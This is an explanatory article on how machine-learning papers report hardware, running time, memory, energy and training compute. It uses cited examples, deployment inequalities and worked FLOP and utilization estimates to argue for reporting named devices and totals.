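# Reporting the hardware and running time that machine-learning methods need

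## What a compute report says and who needs it

Machine learning means fitting a mathematical model to data so that the model can make predictions about new data, such as which objects appear in a photograph or how a sentence reads in another language. Every machine-learning method needs hardware to run on and uses time, memory and electricity. A paper's compute statement reports these requirements. Many papers have a compute statement with little detail or none at all, so their readers can learn how accurate a method is without learning whether it would run on their own hardware.

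*A lightweight convolutional neural network for target detection in an edge environment* (Perreault, Ahmad and Czuboka, 2023) describes a system from the defence company Thales that looks for threats through a vehicle's thermal camera. A motion detector picks out warm moving spots in each frame, and a small neural network then classifies each spot as a person, a vehicle, a drone or nothing of interest. The version for detecting people reaches an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 would mean no missed targets and no false alarms. The paper reports a speed of up to 20 frames per second, a power draw under 6 watts and a model size of about one megabyte, and recommends the network for "edge" devices, small computers that sit beside the sensor instead of in a data center. It does not specify the processor, the training hardware or the training time.

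An engineer with a six-watt board cannot tell from this whether it would run at 2 or 20 frames per second. The network runs once for each warm spot, so the frame rate should fall as the number of warm spots rises, and "up to" doesn't specify how many the test scene had. One megabyte is the size of the stored network, but the whole system uses more memory than that while processing a high-resolution frame. Nor can the engineer tell whether retraining the network for a different camera would take an hour or a month.

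### The basic terms

Training fits a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and usually happens once. Inference runs the trained model on a new input and happens every time someone uses the model. The fake-face detector in *Adaptive Gated Deepfake Detection for Low-Resolution and Resource-Constrained Environments* (2026) took about six hours to train on one dataset and 0.14 milliseconds to classify an image. Fast training does not imply fast inference. DefakeHop++, another detector in the same comparison, trained fairly quickly but had the slowest inference of all.

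A CPU (central processing unit) is the general-purpose processor in every laptop and phone. In *Edge-Friendly UAV Wildfire Smoke and Flame Detection*, a small fire detector ran at 5.9 frames per second on the CPU of a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, using about 6.8 watts. A GPU (graphics processing unit) does thousands of small calculations at once, which suits neural networks. A big desktop card such as NVIDIA's RTX 4090 can draw 450 watts. An embedded board is a complete small computer designed to be built into a device such as a drone or camera. NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which have a modest GPU, run on roughly 5 to 25 watts. A microcontroller is a single chip, like the one in a thermostat, that often has a few hundred kilobytes of working memory and draws milliwatts.

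Latency is the time from an input's arrival to the finished output. *Lightweight YOLOv8-based real-time detection of pine wilt disease from drone imagery* reports a detector of diseased trees that takes 4.98 milliseconds per frame on an RTX 4090 and 38.4 on a Jetson Nano. Throughput is the number of inputs processed per second, usually given for video in frames per second (FPS). When a machine handles one input at a time, throughput is one divided by latency, so 38.4 milliseconds per frame is 26 FPS. This formula doesn't hold when the batch size, the number of inputs processed together, is greater than one. If a GPU takes 80 milliseconds to process a batch of 32 images, its throughput is 400 images per second, but the latency for each image is 80 milliseconds.

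FLOPs are floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up a computation. The tree-disease detector needs 4.9 billion of them per frame. FLOP/s is the number a machine performs per second. GPU-hours are the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours each was in use. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) reports that the larger version of the original Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, used eight GPUs for 84 hours, or 672 GPU-hours.

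Peak memory is the most memory a program occupies at any point while running. It exceeds the size of the stored model because intermediate results need room too. Quantization means storing the model's numbers with fewer bits. *A lightweight vision-based framework for automated aero-engine blade damage inspection* shows the usual effect for its detector on a Jetson Orin Nano. Going from 16 bits to 8 cut latency from 55 to 30 milliseconds and memory from 1.1 to 0.85 gigabytes, while the main accuracy score fell from 94.2 to 93.9. Power rose from 8.5 to 9 watts, but energy per frame fell from about 0.47 to 0.27 joules because each frame took much less time. In the Thales figures, Perreault and colleagues list a drop from 0.993 to only 0.942 megabytes when going from 32 bits to 8, although the stored numbers should shrink to about a quarter of their size. They don't describe their software, so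 a reader can only guess why.

That software is the software stack: the framework, compiler, libraries and drivers between the model and the chip, with their versions. The tree-disease group timed a standard small detector, YOLOv8n, at 55.75 milliseconds per frame on a Jetson Nano, or about 18 FPS. *Object detection algorithm for eggs of Pomacea canaliculata*, a study of snail eggs in rice paddies, reports 4.98 FPS for YOLOv8n on a Jetson Nano. The gap may be due to software, image size or the board's power setting, and the two groups also list different parameter counts for the model. The snail-egg group reached 48.6 FPS with TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for speeding up inference, but they had also altered the network, so it is unclear how much of the tenfold gain came from the software.

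### Three readers

People read a compute statement to repeat an experiment, use a method, or study the field as a whole, and they need different numbers for each purpose.

Someone repeating an experiment needs the training hardware, the training time and the number of runs. The number of runs is easy to leave out, but repeated runs can account for most of the computation. Strubell and colleagues went through the logs of one of their own projects, a model that analyzes sentence structure, and found 4,789 training jobs over 172 days, which took about 240,000 GPU-hours in all. Training a single model took about 120 GPU-hours, a two-thousandth of the total. When a paper leaves out the search for good settings, others have to reconstruct it. In *Show Your Work* (2019), Dodge, Gururangan, Card and colleagues estimated that a random search over the settings of BiDAF, a question-answering model,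 would take 18 GPU-days before the expected result matched the published one.

Someone deploying a method may not care about any of that, since the trained model is often available to download. They need to know latency, memory and power on a particular device, at the batch size the application will use. *TRUE-Colon* (2026), a study of software that spots polyps during colonoscopy, reports the speed of four detectors on one NVIDIA H100, a data-center GPU. The detectors handle one frame at a time, and the timings include processing before and after the network. All four exceed 30 FPS, the customary threshold for real-time video, and the slowest runs at 37.5 FPS. A hospital with an H100 can tell that all four are fast enough, but a clinic with an ordinary workstation learns only that one of them has little speed to spare on a far more powerful machine. This mismatch between the hardware tested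 and the hardware used is common. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids for blind people, finds that most work on compressing models reports latency on desktop GPUs, although the aids have to run on a mid-range phone.

A report can also serve the deployer well and nobody else. *An Ultra-Lightweight Fish Detection Model for Real-Time Aquatic Animal Monitoring* gives the board (a Jetson Orin Nano), the number format, the batch size of 1 and the image size, and it notes that its latency of 42 to 53 milliseconds covers the model's inference but not the path from camera to display. A fish farmer's engineer would need little more, but these figures don't show how much compute training took.

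Researchers who study the field, and officials who make policy for it, need totals they can compare across papers. "Eight GPUs for 84 hours" tells a person repeating the Transformer experiment nearly everything they want to know, but converting it to FLOPs requires a guess about how busy the chips were. The name of a GPU alone is even less informative, because the same hardware can be used for a short inference run or for prolonged training, as *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) points out. *Real-time Object Detection and Associated Hardware Accelerators Targeting Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) could not rank systems by frames per second per watt, as intended, because most of the papers it reviewed gave no power figure. It divided speed by the operation count instead, which is a different quantity. *Parking space detection using computer vision* (Yunganina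 Mamani, Cori Coarite and colleagues, 2026) concludes that frame rates cannot be compared reliably across studies without the hardware, input resolution, batch size and inference settings. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) takes numerical comparisons literally only within a single paper, unless workload, hardware, software versions, batching and metrics all match.

### Calls for reporting since 2019

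Three papers from the summer of 2019 shaped the discussion of compute reporting. Strubell and colleagues trained well-known language models on their own GPUs for up to a day each, sampled the power draw, and multiplied it by the training times in the original papers to estimate the total energy used. They asked researchers to report training time, computational resources, and how sensitive a model is to its hyperparameters (the settings people choose before training), so that later users could judge whether they had the resources to use the method.

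Strubell and colleagues estimated that one neural architecture search at Google, an automated trial of thousands of network designs, emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide. Two years later, Patterson and colleagues showed in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) that the search had emitted 3.2 tonnes, nearly ninety times less, a figure that *Primer* (2021) repeats. The earlier estimate had the machine time about right, at 32,623 hours (1,359 days) on Google's TPU chips against 1,360 days in the later account. The error came from details that Strubell and colleagues, as outsiders, had to fill in. There was no public power figure for the chips, so they converted the search to GPUs in an average American data center. They also assumed that each trial used a large model with batches of 32,768, when the search had used batches of 4,096.

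Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, wanted efficiency to count as a research result alongside accuracy. In a sample of 60 conference papers they found that accuracy was the target of 90% of those from ACL, a language-processing conference, and 75% of those from CVPR, a computer-vision one. They summed up the cost of a result R in a proportion:

Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H

Here E is the computation needed to process one example, D is the size of the training set and H is the number of hyperparameter experiments. Doubling any one of them doubles the total computation. The original *Green AI* paper recommends reporting the total number of floating-point operations instead of running time, because running time varies with the hardware, the number of cores and other work on the machine. It acknowledges that an operation count ignores memory and that two implementations of one model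 can do different amounts of work. The count makes sense for comparing research across laboratories, but it leaves out what a deployer wants to know, which is how the method behaves on one particular machine. *Green AI* (2025), a later review with the same title, finds that the literature still relies on the original paper's definition.

Dodge and colleagues showed that the budget can decide which method wins. On a task of rating the sentiment of film reviews, simple logistic regression beat a neural network when each got fewer than ten hyperparameter trials, and lost when both got more. The logistic regression trained in 1.56 seconds on a laptop-class CPU and the network in 39 seconds on a GPU. The authors proposed that papers plot the expected best score as a function of the number of trials n, which they estimate from trials already run:

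E[best of n] = Σ v · (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ)

V is the score of one random trial, and the sum runs over the observed scores v. The bracket is the chance that the best of n trials scores exactly v, computed as the chance that all n score at most v minus the chance that all score below it. A reply, *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), proved that the estimate is too low on average. The formula in effect draws n times from the finished trials with replacement, so with 50 trials and n = 50 it misses the best one about 36% of the time. This objection applies to the curve but not to the original paper's checklist, which asks for the computing infrastructure and the average running time of every method. Of fifty papers from EMNLP 2018, another language-processing conference, 18% gave the infrastructure and 14% the running time.

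In *Please Report Your Compute*, published in Communications of the ACM in 2023, Sevilla and colleagues argued that forecasters and regulators could not follow the growth of training compute without published totals. They estimated that it had grown from 7 × 10⁵ FLOPs for the Perceptron of 1958 to as much as 3 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. They found that none of the papers that won awards or honorable mentions at three leading conferences of 2021 (ICLR, AAAI and NeurIPS) had stated its compute in unambiguous terms, such as a count of operations. They did not accept hardware plus training time as a substitute, so a paper that reported both would have failed their test, although it would have given most of what a person repeating the work needs. Their result therefore does not show how many of the papers named their hardware.

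*Efficient Deep Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) takes up the deployer's complaint, warning that a model labelled "efficient" after GPU tests may be too slow on a hospital's CPU-only workstation. It asks each group to state the device, its memory capacity, its power mode, its thermal limits and what else was running on it during the test, but does not ask everyone to test on the same hardware.

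## Why a method's practical value depends on the hardware it needs

A deployment claim is a statement that a method is fit for use in some real setting, such as "real-time" or "suitable for edge devices". It means that on a certain device the method meets its deadline, fits in memory, stays within an energy budget and costs less than its output is worth. With m for the method and d for the device, these are four inequalities:

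L(m, d) ≤ T

M(m, d) ≤ R(d)

n · E(m, d) ≤ B

C(m, d) < V

L is the latency and T is the deadline. M is the peak memory and R is the device's free memory. E is the energy per input, n is the number of inputs between battery charges, and B is the energy in a full battery. C is the cost of processing one input, including a share of the hardware's price, and V is the output's value to the user.

Accuracy affects only V. A more accurate detector is worth more per image, so it can justify a higher cost, but its accuracy does not help satisfy the first three inequalities.

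All four conditions refer to the device. If a paper doesn't name one, its claim can be read in two ways. It could mean that the conditions hold on some device, which is true of almost any method if the machine is big enough and the user rich enough. Or it could mean that they hold on every device, which is false of almost any neural network because a microcontroller has too little memory to hold it. Neither reading helps an engineer with a particular board. The method may run well on that board, but if it doesn't, the engineer hasn't shown the paper to be wrong, because the paper didn't specify a device. The claim is therefore untestable, even if the paper reports 99% accuracy.

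### A camera and a deadline

Suppose a detector takes 8 milliseconds per image on a machine that its authors don't name, and a camera delivers a frame every 33 milliseconds. If the target device is 3 times slower, the detector takes 24 milliseconds and keeps up with the camera. If the device is 5 times slower, the detector takes 40 milliseconds, so frames pile up or the system skips some. The detector can keep up only if the device is at most about 4.1 times slower.

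Real slowdowns fall on both sides of that limit. The tree-disease detector described earlier took 7.7 times as long on a Jetson Nano as on an RTX 4090. *Efficient Deep Learning for Medical Imaging* includes a benchmark of two small image classifiers on a desktop GPU (an RTX 3070 Ti) and a desktop CPU (an Intel i7-12700K). MobileOne-S0 was 4.3 times slower on the CPU, and EfficientFormerV2-S0 was 2.7 times slower. The 8-millisecond detector would just miss its deadline with the first ratio and meet it easily with the second, so a reader who guessed both machines correctly could still be wrong about whether the detector is fast enough.

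Florez-Zela (2026), in *Beyond aggregate scores*, applied almost the same deadline to six real networks. They judge from a camera image whether a driver's eyes are open, and they ran on a Jetson Nano. Each had 33.333 milliseconds to process a pair of eyes, and 95% of runs had to finish within that time. Florez-Zela combined three requirements by multiplication:

z = g_par · g_lat · g_safe

Each g is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The first requires the version compiled for the board to reproduce the original network's outputs, and the second requires the network to meet the deadline. The third, the safety requirement, is that the network recognize at least half of the open eyes and half of the blinks under every kind of image degradation tested. Failing any requirement makes the product zero, however well the network does on the others. Only MobileNetV3-Large and ShuffleNetV2 met the deadline,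 and both failed the safety requirement, so no network was eligible. On clean images, all six had scored between 0.957 and 0.979 on the main accuracy measure, so a reader who saw only those scores would have thought all six were good candidates.

Energy use can also reverse a ranking by accuracy. *Beyond Algorithmic Accuracy* (Budak Akbal and Bayhan, 2026), a review of AI for managing insect pests, compares a 95% accurate detector that drains its battery in two days with a 91% accurate one that runs for a month. If those figures are detection rates, insects arrive evenly and nobody changes the battery, the first detects about 6% of a month's insects and the second 91%.

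A chip in a small device has to run fast enough without using too much power, so speed and energy use need separate checks. *Edge Deployment of Small Language Models* (2025) compares chips by the number of tokens, or word fragments, they generate per joule. Server-grade CPUs did badly on this measure, while a low-power ARM CPU, the type of processor found in phones, was slow but nearly as efficient as the GPU.

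A model's parameter count gives only the minimum memory it needs. MobileOne-S0 has 2.08 million parameters, or about 8 megabytes at four bytes each, but in the medical-imaging benchmark the running program used 832 megabytes on the CPU and 1,156 on the GPU. The software framework presumably took up most of that memory.

A model's accuracy and throughput depend on how it is run as well as on the device. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* plots both for 24 configurations of one model family on a single hardware target. The configurations differ in number format, compiler and batch size, and nineteen of them are worse than some other configuration in both accuracy and throughput. An application can use only those that meet its minimum accuracy and minimum throughput. A claim about performance on a device therefore needs to include these settings.

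### Two papers with different claims

Faults in electrical transformers, the oil-filled machines that change voltage in a power grid, show up in inspection logs, in gases dissolved in the oil and on the outside of the casing. In *Multimodal Defect Recognition for Electrical Transformers Based on Improved Dempster–Shafer Evidence Fusion*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model for each kind of evidence and combined the results. On an RTX 3090, a large desktop GPU, the three models took about 121 milliseconds per case. The text model took 27 milliseconds, the gas model 2 and the image model 92. Together the models have 105 million parameters, take up 415 megabytes on disk and used at most 905 megabytes of GPU memory.

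The paper acknowledges that "an RTX 3090 is not an edge device" and concludes that the system is small, without claiming that it would meet the needs of any particular substation. This is not entirely consistent with an earlier passage, which describes the models as deployable on "edge servers or station-side platforms". The reported 415 megabytes are too much for any microcontroller. The image model accounts for three quarters of the time and is a standard detector, YOLOv11n, so an engineer can time it on the board in question and roughly estimate the total. The paper also notes that using smaller images, or skipping a second pass over a mirrored copy of each image, would cut the time considerably. It states no deadline, and a few seconds might be fast enough for an inspection log or an oil sample.

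In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Inter-Session Re-Calibration of Ultrasound-Based HMIs*, Lykourinas, Rottenberg and colleagues (2024) describe a network that identifies the hand gesture a person intends from ultrasound signals recorded by an armband, which could let an amputee control a prosthetic hand. They call the network suitable for resource-constrained devices because one pass takes between 10 and 150 million floating-point operations, a range they take from earlier work. They also report that it runs in 0.58 milliseconds on "our GPU" and 1.21 on "our CPU", while prosthetic control allows 100 to 250 milliseconds. Because they name neither chip, these times don't show how fast the network would run on a resource-constrained device.

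The authors may well be right about some devices. A device 80 times slower than the tested CPU would still finish within 100 milliseconds, so a phone would very likely be fast enough. But the authors also suggest building the network into a prosthetic socket or an armband, where the processor might be a microcontroller. The network needs about 88 million operations. A microcontroller that runs at 168 megahertz and completes one operation per cycle would take about half a second, twice the longer limit. A chip that completes a billion operations per second would take 88 milliseconds, which leaves little of the shorter limit for recording and filtering the ultrasound. Whether the network is fast enough therefore depends on the chip. Whether it meets the energy condition is also unknown, because the authors report no power or energy figure.

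Networks with similar operation counts can have very different running times, because the counts leave out, among other things, the time a chip spends moving data. The paper's table gives 87.77 million operations for the new network and 85.34 million for the older one it replaces. The two counts are 3% apart, and both fall within the range the paper cites. Yet the new network took 2.3 times as long on the GPU and 6.3 times as long on the CPU. (The table appears to swap the two networks' parameter counts. It lists 401,382 for the new network, but the text gives 50,582, which fits the listed memory of 0.193 megabytes.)

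### Tying "lightweight" to a hardware tier

Budak Akbal and Bayhan propose a simple rule for such claims, that authors should always tie the word "lightweight" to a hardware tier, a class of devices with similar limits. They distinguish four tiers:

| Hardware tier | Examples | What it can typically run |
|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | ESP32, STM32 | Heavily quantized models that wake up when something happens |
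| Single-board computer | Raspberry Pi | Larger image networks at moderate frame rates |
| Smartphone | | Models between the tiers above and below, with highly optimized software |
| Embedded GPU board | NVIDIA Jetson | Much larger detectors and video |

A model that runs in real time on a Jetson may be unable to do so on a microcontroller because the chip has too little working memory or storage, its software lacks an operation that the network uses, or it overheats. The two reviewers therefore want authors to report the target hardware together with the model's size and number format, peak memory, speed, power draw and behavior after the device has warmed up.

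By this rule, Zhang and colleagues' system is light for a desktop GPU and untested on anything smaller. Lykourinas and colleagues use a single phrase for phones, drones, robots and armbands, although these belong to at least three tiers.

There is no standard set of tiers. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) uses three: mid-range devices, dedicated embedded processors and microcontrollers. "Mid-range" means little to someone who hasn't read the paper's definitions, so it helps to name a device along with the tier. A tier is also only a rough guide to speed, because it covers many different boards, and even boards with the same name can run at very different speeds, as the tree-disease and snail-egg studies showed. Tiers are mainly useful for helping readers see quickly that a method needs hardware they don't have.

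### When only the comparison matters

Many authors claim only that their method is, say, twice as fast as a rival. That ratio can differ between machines, so the reader needs to know which machine they used.

*One Proxy Device Is Enough for Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (2021) reports that networks that are fast on one device tend to be fast on others, especially on devices of the same platform. The paper uses a single device to predict which designs will be fastest on phones, desktop CPUs and GPUs, edge devices and reconfigurable chips, with almost no loss compared with optimizing for each one separately. The agreement can be weak between dissimilar devices, such as a phone and an edge TPU (Google's small AI accelerator), so in such cases the paper corrects the prediction using timings of a few networks on the target device.

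A change of hardware is more likely to alter the size of the gap between two methods than their order. In the medical-imaging benchmark, MobileOne-S0 beat EfficientFormerV2-S0 on both machines, by a factor of 2.3 on the CPU and 3.6 on the GPU. It used 43% less energy per image on the CPU but only 10% less on the GPU, so the CPU figures would overstate how much electricity it saves on a GPU.

A ranking also doesn't show whether a method meets the four conditions. Any ranking of Florez-Zela's six networks would put one of them first, even though none was eligible. A ratio measured on someone else's machine can help the engineer choose which of two methods to try first, but the engineer needs absolute numbers to decide whether to install the winner.

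A compute statement doesn't require testing every device, which no author could do, and neither does the checklist in *Efficient Deep Learning for Medical Imaging*. A reader needs only one named device to roughly estimate a method's running time on their own hardware. They can run a standard model on both machines and scale the published time by the ratio of the two running times.

Scaling doesn't work when the target's software cannot run the method. According to the same review, Mamba, a recent type of network whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of its input, often relies on custom code that common inference programs such as ONNX Runtime and TFLite Micro don't support. An author who has tested such a network only on an NVIDIA GPU therefore has no basis for a claim about phones.

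### Ideas that arrive before their hardware

A more serious worry is that demanding practical numbers could lead researchers to abandon good ideas early. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. She dates backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how to adjust each parameter during training, to 1963, and researchers had combined it with deep image networks by 1989. The field took about three decades to accept deep networks as promising, and Hooker blames hardware for much of the delay. CPUs had to pass data through a single channel to memory, and the large matrix multiplications in a neural network exceeded its capacity. GPUs, designed for video games and animation, could do many multiplications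 in parallel, and researchers began to train networks on them in the 2000s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to classify cats. A year later another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. A reviewer who applied the four inequalities to the machines of 1990 would have rejected deep networks.

Hooker argues that specialized chips make this problem worse. A new chip typically costs 30 to 80 million dollars and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have customers. Capsule networks, which were meant to handle rotated objects better, run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, which are optimized for matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that chips tuned for Transformers may hold back other kinds of language model, such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in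 steps. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers to develop algorithms for new hardware before it is widely available. It is hard to know how often good ideas fail for this reason because, as Hooker concedes, nobody can rerun history with different chips.

This is a good argument against rejecting a paper because its method is slow today, but it does not justify leaving out the hardware. The four conditions apply to deployment claims, and an author who presents an early idea does not have to make one. Budak Akbal and Bayhan offer a six-level scale for making this distinction in their own field, from recognizing insects in laboratory images to a system that controls pests and checks the result. A researcher whose project is at the lowest level can say so and does not need to report battery life.

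Early ideas may benefit most from a hardware statement. The argument that capsule networks lost the hardware lottery rests on a comparison between kinds of chip. If their developers had reported only that training was slow, readers would have blamed the idea. Hooker gives another example in unstructured pruning, which removes individual parameters from a network. It compressed networks very well, but most chips in 2020 could not use the gaps to run faster, although the first designs that could were reaching the market. A researcher with such a method could report no speedup on a named GPU and predict one on a chip that skips zeros, which others could test when the chip became available.

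### Falling prices

The last objection concerns the fourth inequality. If AI gets cheaper fast enough, a method that costs too much today will soon be affordable, and a careful statement of its cost will be out of date within a year.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of work at the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents per question. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), puts the drop at about 47% per quarter since 2023 across five benchmarks. Estimates vary greatly with the test and the level of performance. *The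 Price of Progress* (2025) lists earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

The best open models that fit on a consumer GPU trail the most capable models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

If prices fall 13-fold a year, a method that costs ten times what it is worth would break even in about 11 months. However, the price of a given level of performance falls more slowly as that level gets older. Roodman and Bye find that it falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the slower rate, a tenfold drop takes about 18 months. The objection is therefore largely right for a chatbot or a document classifier that runs in a data center, and today's price is a poor reason to dismiss a method for those uses.

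But these figures track the cheapest way to reach a score, and buyers get most of the saving by switching to a newer model. A paper's method is a fixed computation, so without further improvements its cost follows the price of compute. Roodman and Bye say that the price of reaching a score fell six times faster than the price of compute. If they mean the ratio of the exponential rates, compute got cheaper by a factor of about 1.5 a year (the sixth root of 13), and a tenfold drop would take more than five years.

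Many devices are also already in use. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites evidence that embedded hardware can stay in service for more than five years where reliability matters, and that mixed and aging fleets are normal. A company that wants one model for all its machines has to fit it to the oldest board. It can install a better small model on that board later, but the board's memory stays the same even if newer chips get cheaper. Sending the data to a data center would avoid the limit, but it would add a network delay and require a connection. Budak Akbal and Bayhan note that the need for a connection rules out cloud processing in fields with patchy coverage.

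Falling prices don't change deadlines either. The camera will still deliver a frame every 33 milliseconds next year, and the wearer of a prosthetic hand will still notice a half-second delay. Because a lower price per answer doesn't make the answer arrive faster, falling prices make only the fourth inequality easier to satisfy. The first three become easier to satisfy only if the hardware or the method changes.

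Changes in GPU rental prices make it more important to report hardware alongside any cost in dollars. A reader can estimate what training the original Transformer would cost now by multiplying its 672 GPU-hours by the current rental price of a comparable GPU, but couldn't do so from a 2017 dollar figure alone.

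## Recording the cost of training

The resources a training run uses are easier to log during the run than to reconstruct afterwards. The log should start with the chip model, the number of chips, and the memory on each one. NVIDIA sold the A100, a data-center GPU, with 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory, and a run that fills the larger version won't fit on the smaller one without changes. If the run uses several machines, the log should also name the interconnect, the network that carries data between them, because chips sit idle while they wait for data.

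The next items to record are the start and end times and what the time between them includes. *Backward-State Policy Is Part of the Learning Algorithm* (2026) multiplies the logged time between training steps by eight, the number of GPUs. The logged time includes pauses to evaluate and save the model but leaves out start-up.

A chip's top speed depends on numeric precision, the number of bits used for each number. The H100, the A100's successor, peaks at 989 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers, according to *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026). *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its database of models, gives the example of MedBERT, which was trained for a week on one V100 GPU. Its developers reported neither the precision nor whether they used the chip's fast matrix units, and not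 knowing these details could alone change a FLOP estimate fourfold.

Software versions and settings matter too. Pedersen and colleagues describe a slow run on 256 H100s in which someone had left a debugging option on. Turning it off made the GPUs 2.5 times as busy. Anyone who rents machines should also record the cloud instance type. From a name like Amazon's p4d.24xlarge, a reader can find the type and number of chips, the memory, the network and the current price.

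### Two ways to estimate training FLOPs

The first way starts from the model:

training FLOPs ≈ forward-pass FLOPs × samples × epochs × 3

A forward pass turns one input into a prediction, and an epoch is one pass over the training data. The 3 in the formula accounts for the backward pass, which calculates how to correct the network. At each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's weights and how it depends on the layer's inputs, which is used to correct the previous layer. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the total is 1 for the forward pass plus 2 for the backward pass. The CVPR conference's compute form uses the same formula but describes the 3 as a forward pass, a backward pass and a gradient update. The update usually takes little computation because it happens only once per batch.

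The multiplier of 3 is approximate. The first layer skips one of the two backward-pass calculations because it has no layer before it, while very small batches make the updates take relatively more computation. Epoch AI puts the ratio of backward to forward operations between 1 and 3, so the multiplier can range from 2 to 4, though it is almost always close to 3 for deep image networks with large batches.

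A Transformer language model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, so the formula becomes 6 × parameters × tokens. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) applies this formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens and gets 7.5 × 10²² FLOPs. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

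Authors should say how they counted operations, because conventions differ and counting by hand is error-prone. Some software counts a multiplication plus an addition as one operation, but chip makers count two. In Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, the result of a worked example for a network that reads sequences of 400 × 400 images is about 700 times too high. The calculation for the image layer squares the image's height and width, although the guide's own table of formulas does not.

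The second way starts from the hardware:

training FLOPs ≈ chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of the peak speed that the run achieves. Suppose eight A100s run for 72 hours, which is 576 GPU-hours or 2.07 million GPU-seconds. The A100's peak with 16-bit numbers is 312 TFLOP/s. At 40% utilization, the run takes

8 × 259,200 × 312 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

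Readers can check a GPU-hour total more easily if the chip count and duration appear beside it. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a language model, gives a total of about 250,000 GPU-hours, with 235,000 for pretraining, 2,000 for a phase with long texts and 4,000 for later stages. These add up to only 241,000. But the long-text phase ran for about 20 hours on up to 512 GPUs, which is at most about 10,240 GPU-hours. Using that figure instead of 2,000 would bring the sum to 249,240. The 2,000 may be a count of machine-hours, since the GPUs were in 128 machines.

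### Utilization

The usual measure is model FLOPs utilization (MFU), which divides the operations per second the model requires by the chip's peak. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 558 TFLOP/s on H100s, or 56% of the official peak of 989. It also gives 70%, measured against 794.5 TFLOP/s, an estimate of the most an H100 can achieve in practice. A reader who combined the 70% with the official peak would overestimate the FLOPs by about a quarter, so a paper that reports utilization needs to state which peak it used.

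MFU is accurate only if the operation count is. Pedersen and colleagues checked MFU against counters on the chip, which record how often the matrix units are busy and how fast the clock runs. Across 608 training jobs on H100s, both methods gave an average of about 25%. For one 288-GPU job, though, the training software reported 54% and the counters 26%. The software had counted operations as if parts of the model were four times as wide as they were, and after a correction it reported 18%. The counters tend to read slightly high because they include wasted work, such as multiplying the zeros that pad a matrix.

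Higher utilization doesn't always mean higher speed. In a run on 6,144 GPUs, Pedersen and colleagues saw utilization rise when the operators switched from a mixture of 4-, 8- and 16-bit numbers to 16-bit numbers alone. The speed stayed roughly the same, but utilization is measured as a share of the hardware's peak speed, which was lower with 16-bit numbers alone.

When a paper doesn't report utilization, readers have to guess it. If they assume 40% and the true figure is 20%, their estimate of training compute will be twice as high as it should be. Epoch AI takes 30–50% as typical of large distributed runs, and *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1. But EngGPT2 averaged 21%, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 18% for pretraining and 7.7% for a stage with very long texts. The Beam figures leave out the operations that relate tokens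 to one another. These were about 2% of the total in pretraining but may be a larger share with long texts, so the 7.7% may be low partly because they weren't counted.

The table applies these figures to the 576 A100 GPU-hours.

| Source of the utilization figure | Utilization | Estimated FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Beam, very long texts | 7.7% | 0.5 × 10²⁰ |
| EngGPT2, average | 21% | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 608 jobs | 25% | 1.6 × 10²⁰ |
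| Llama 3.1 | 38–43% | 2.5–2.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Deep Ignorance | 56% | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |

The highest estimate is about seven times the lowest. An author can remove this uncertainty by reporting the number of samples or tokens processed per second, which training software usually prints.

### The final run and the whole project

A compute statement should report both the compute used for the final training run and the total used for the project. The first is what a reader would need to train the model with the settings already known. The total also includes the search for those settings, ablations (runs that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes) and failed runs. In the project that Strubell and colleagues examined, the total was 2,000 times the compute needed to train one model.

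*Tracing the Evolution of Oracle Bone Characters Across Three Millennia* (2026) has a simple scheme for this. Each main run used two H100s for about 18 hours, or 36 GPU-hours, and five runs took 180. Searches, reproductions of rival methods and failed jobs go into separate categories, and the total is

C = Σ g · h

where g is the number of GPUs a job had and h is the hours it lasted. Each job counts once, even if several analyses use the resulting model.

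*A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on models of brain scans, reports using 10,347 GPU-hours, of which pretraining took 91.5% and tests on other tasks took the rest. Work with the largest of the six main training sets accounted for 46% of the total, so a group that wanted to repeat only that part could plan for about 4,800 GPU-hours.

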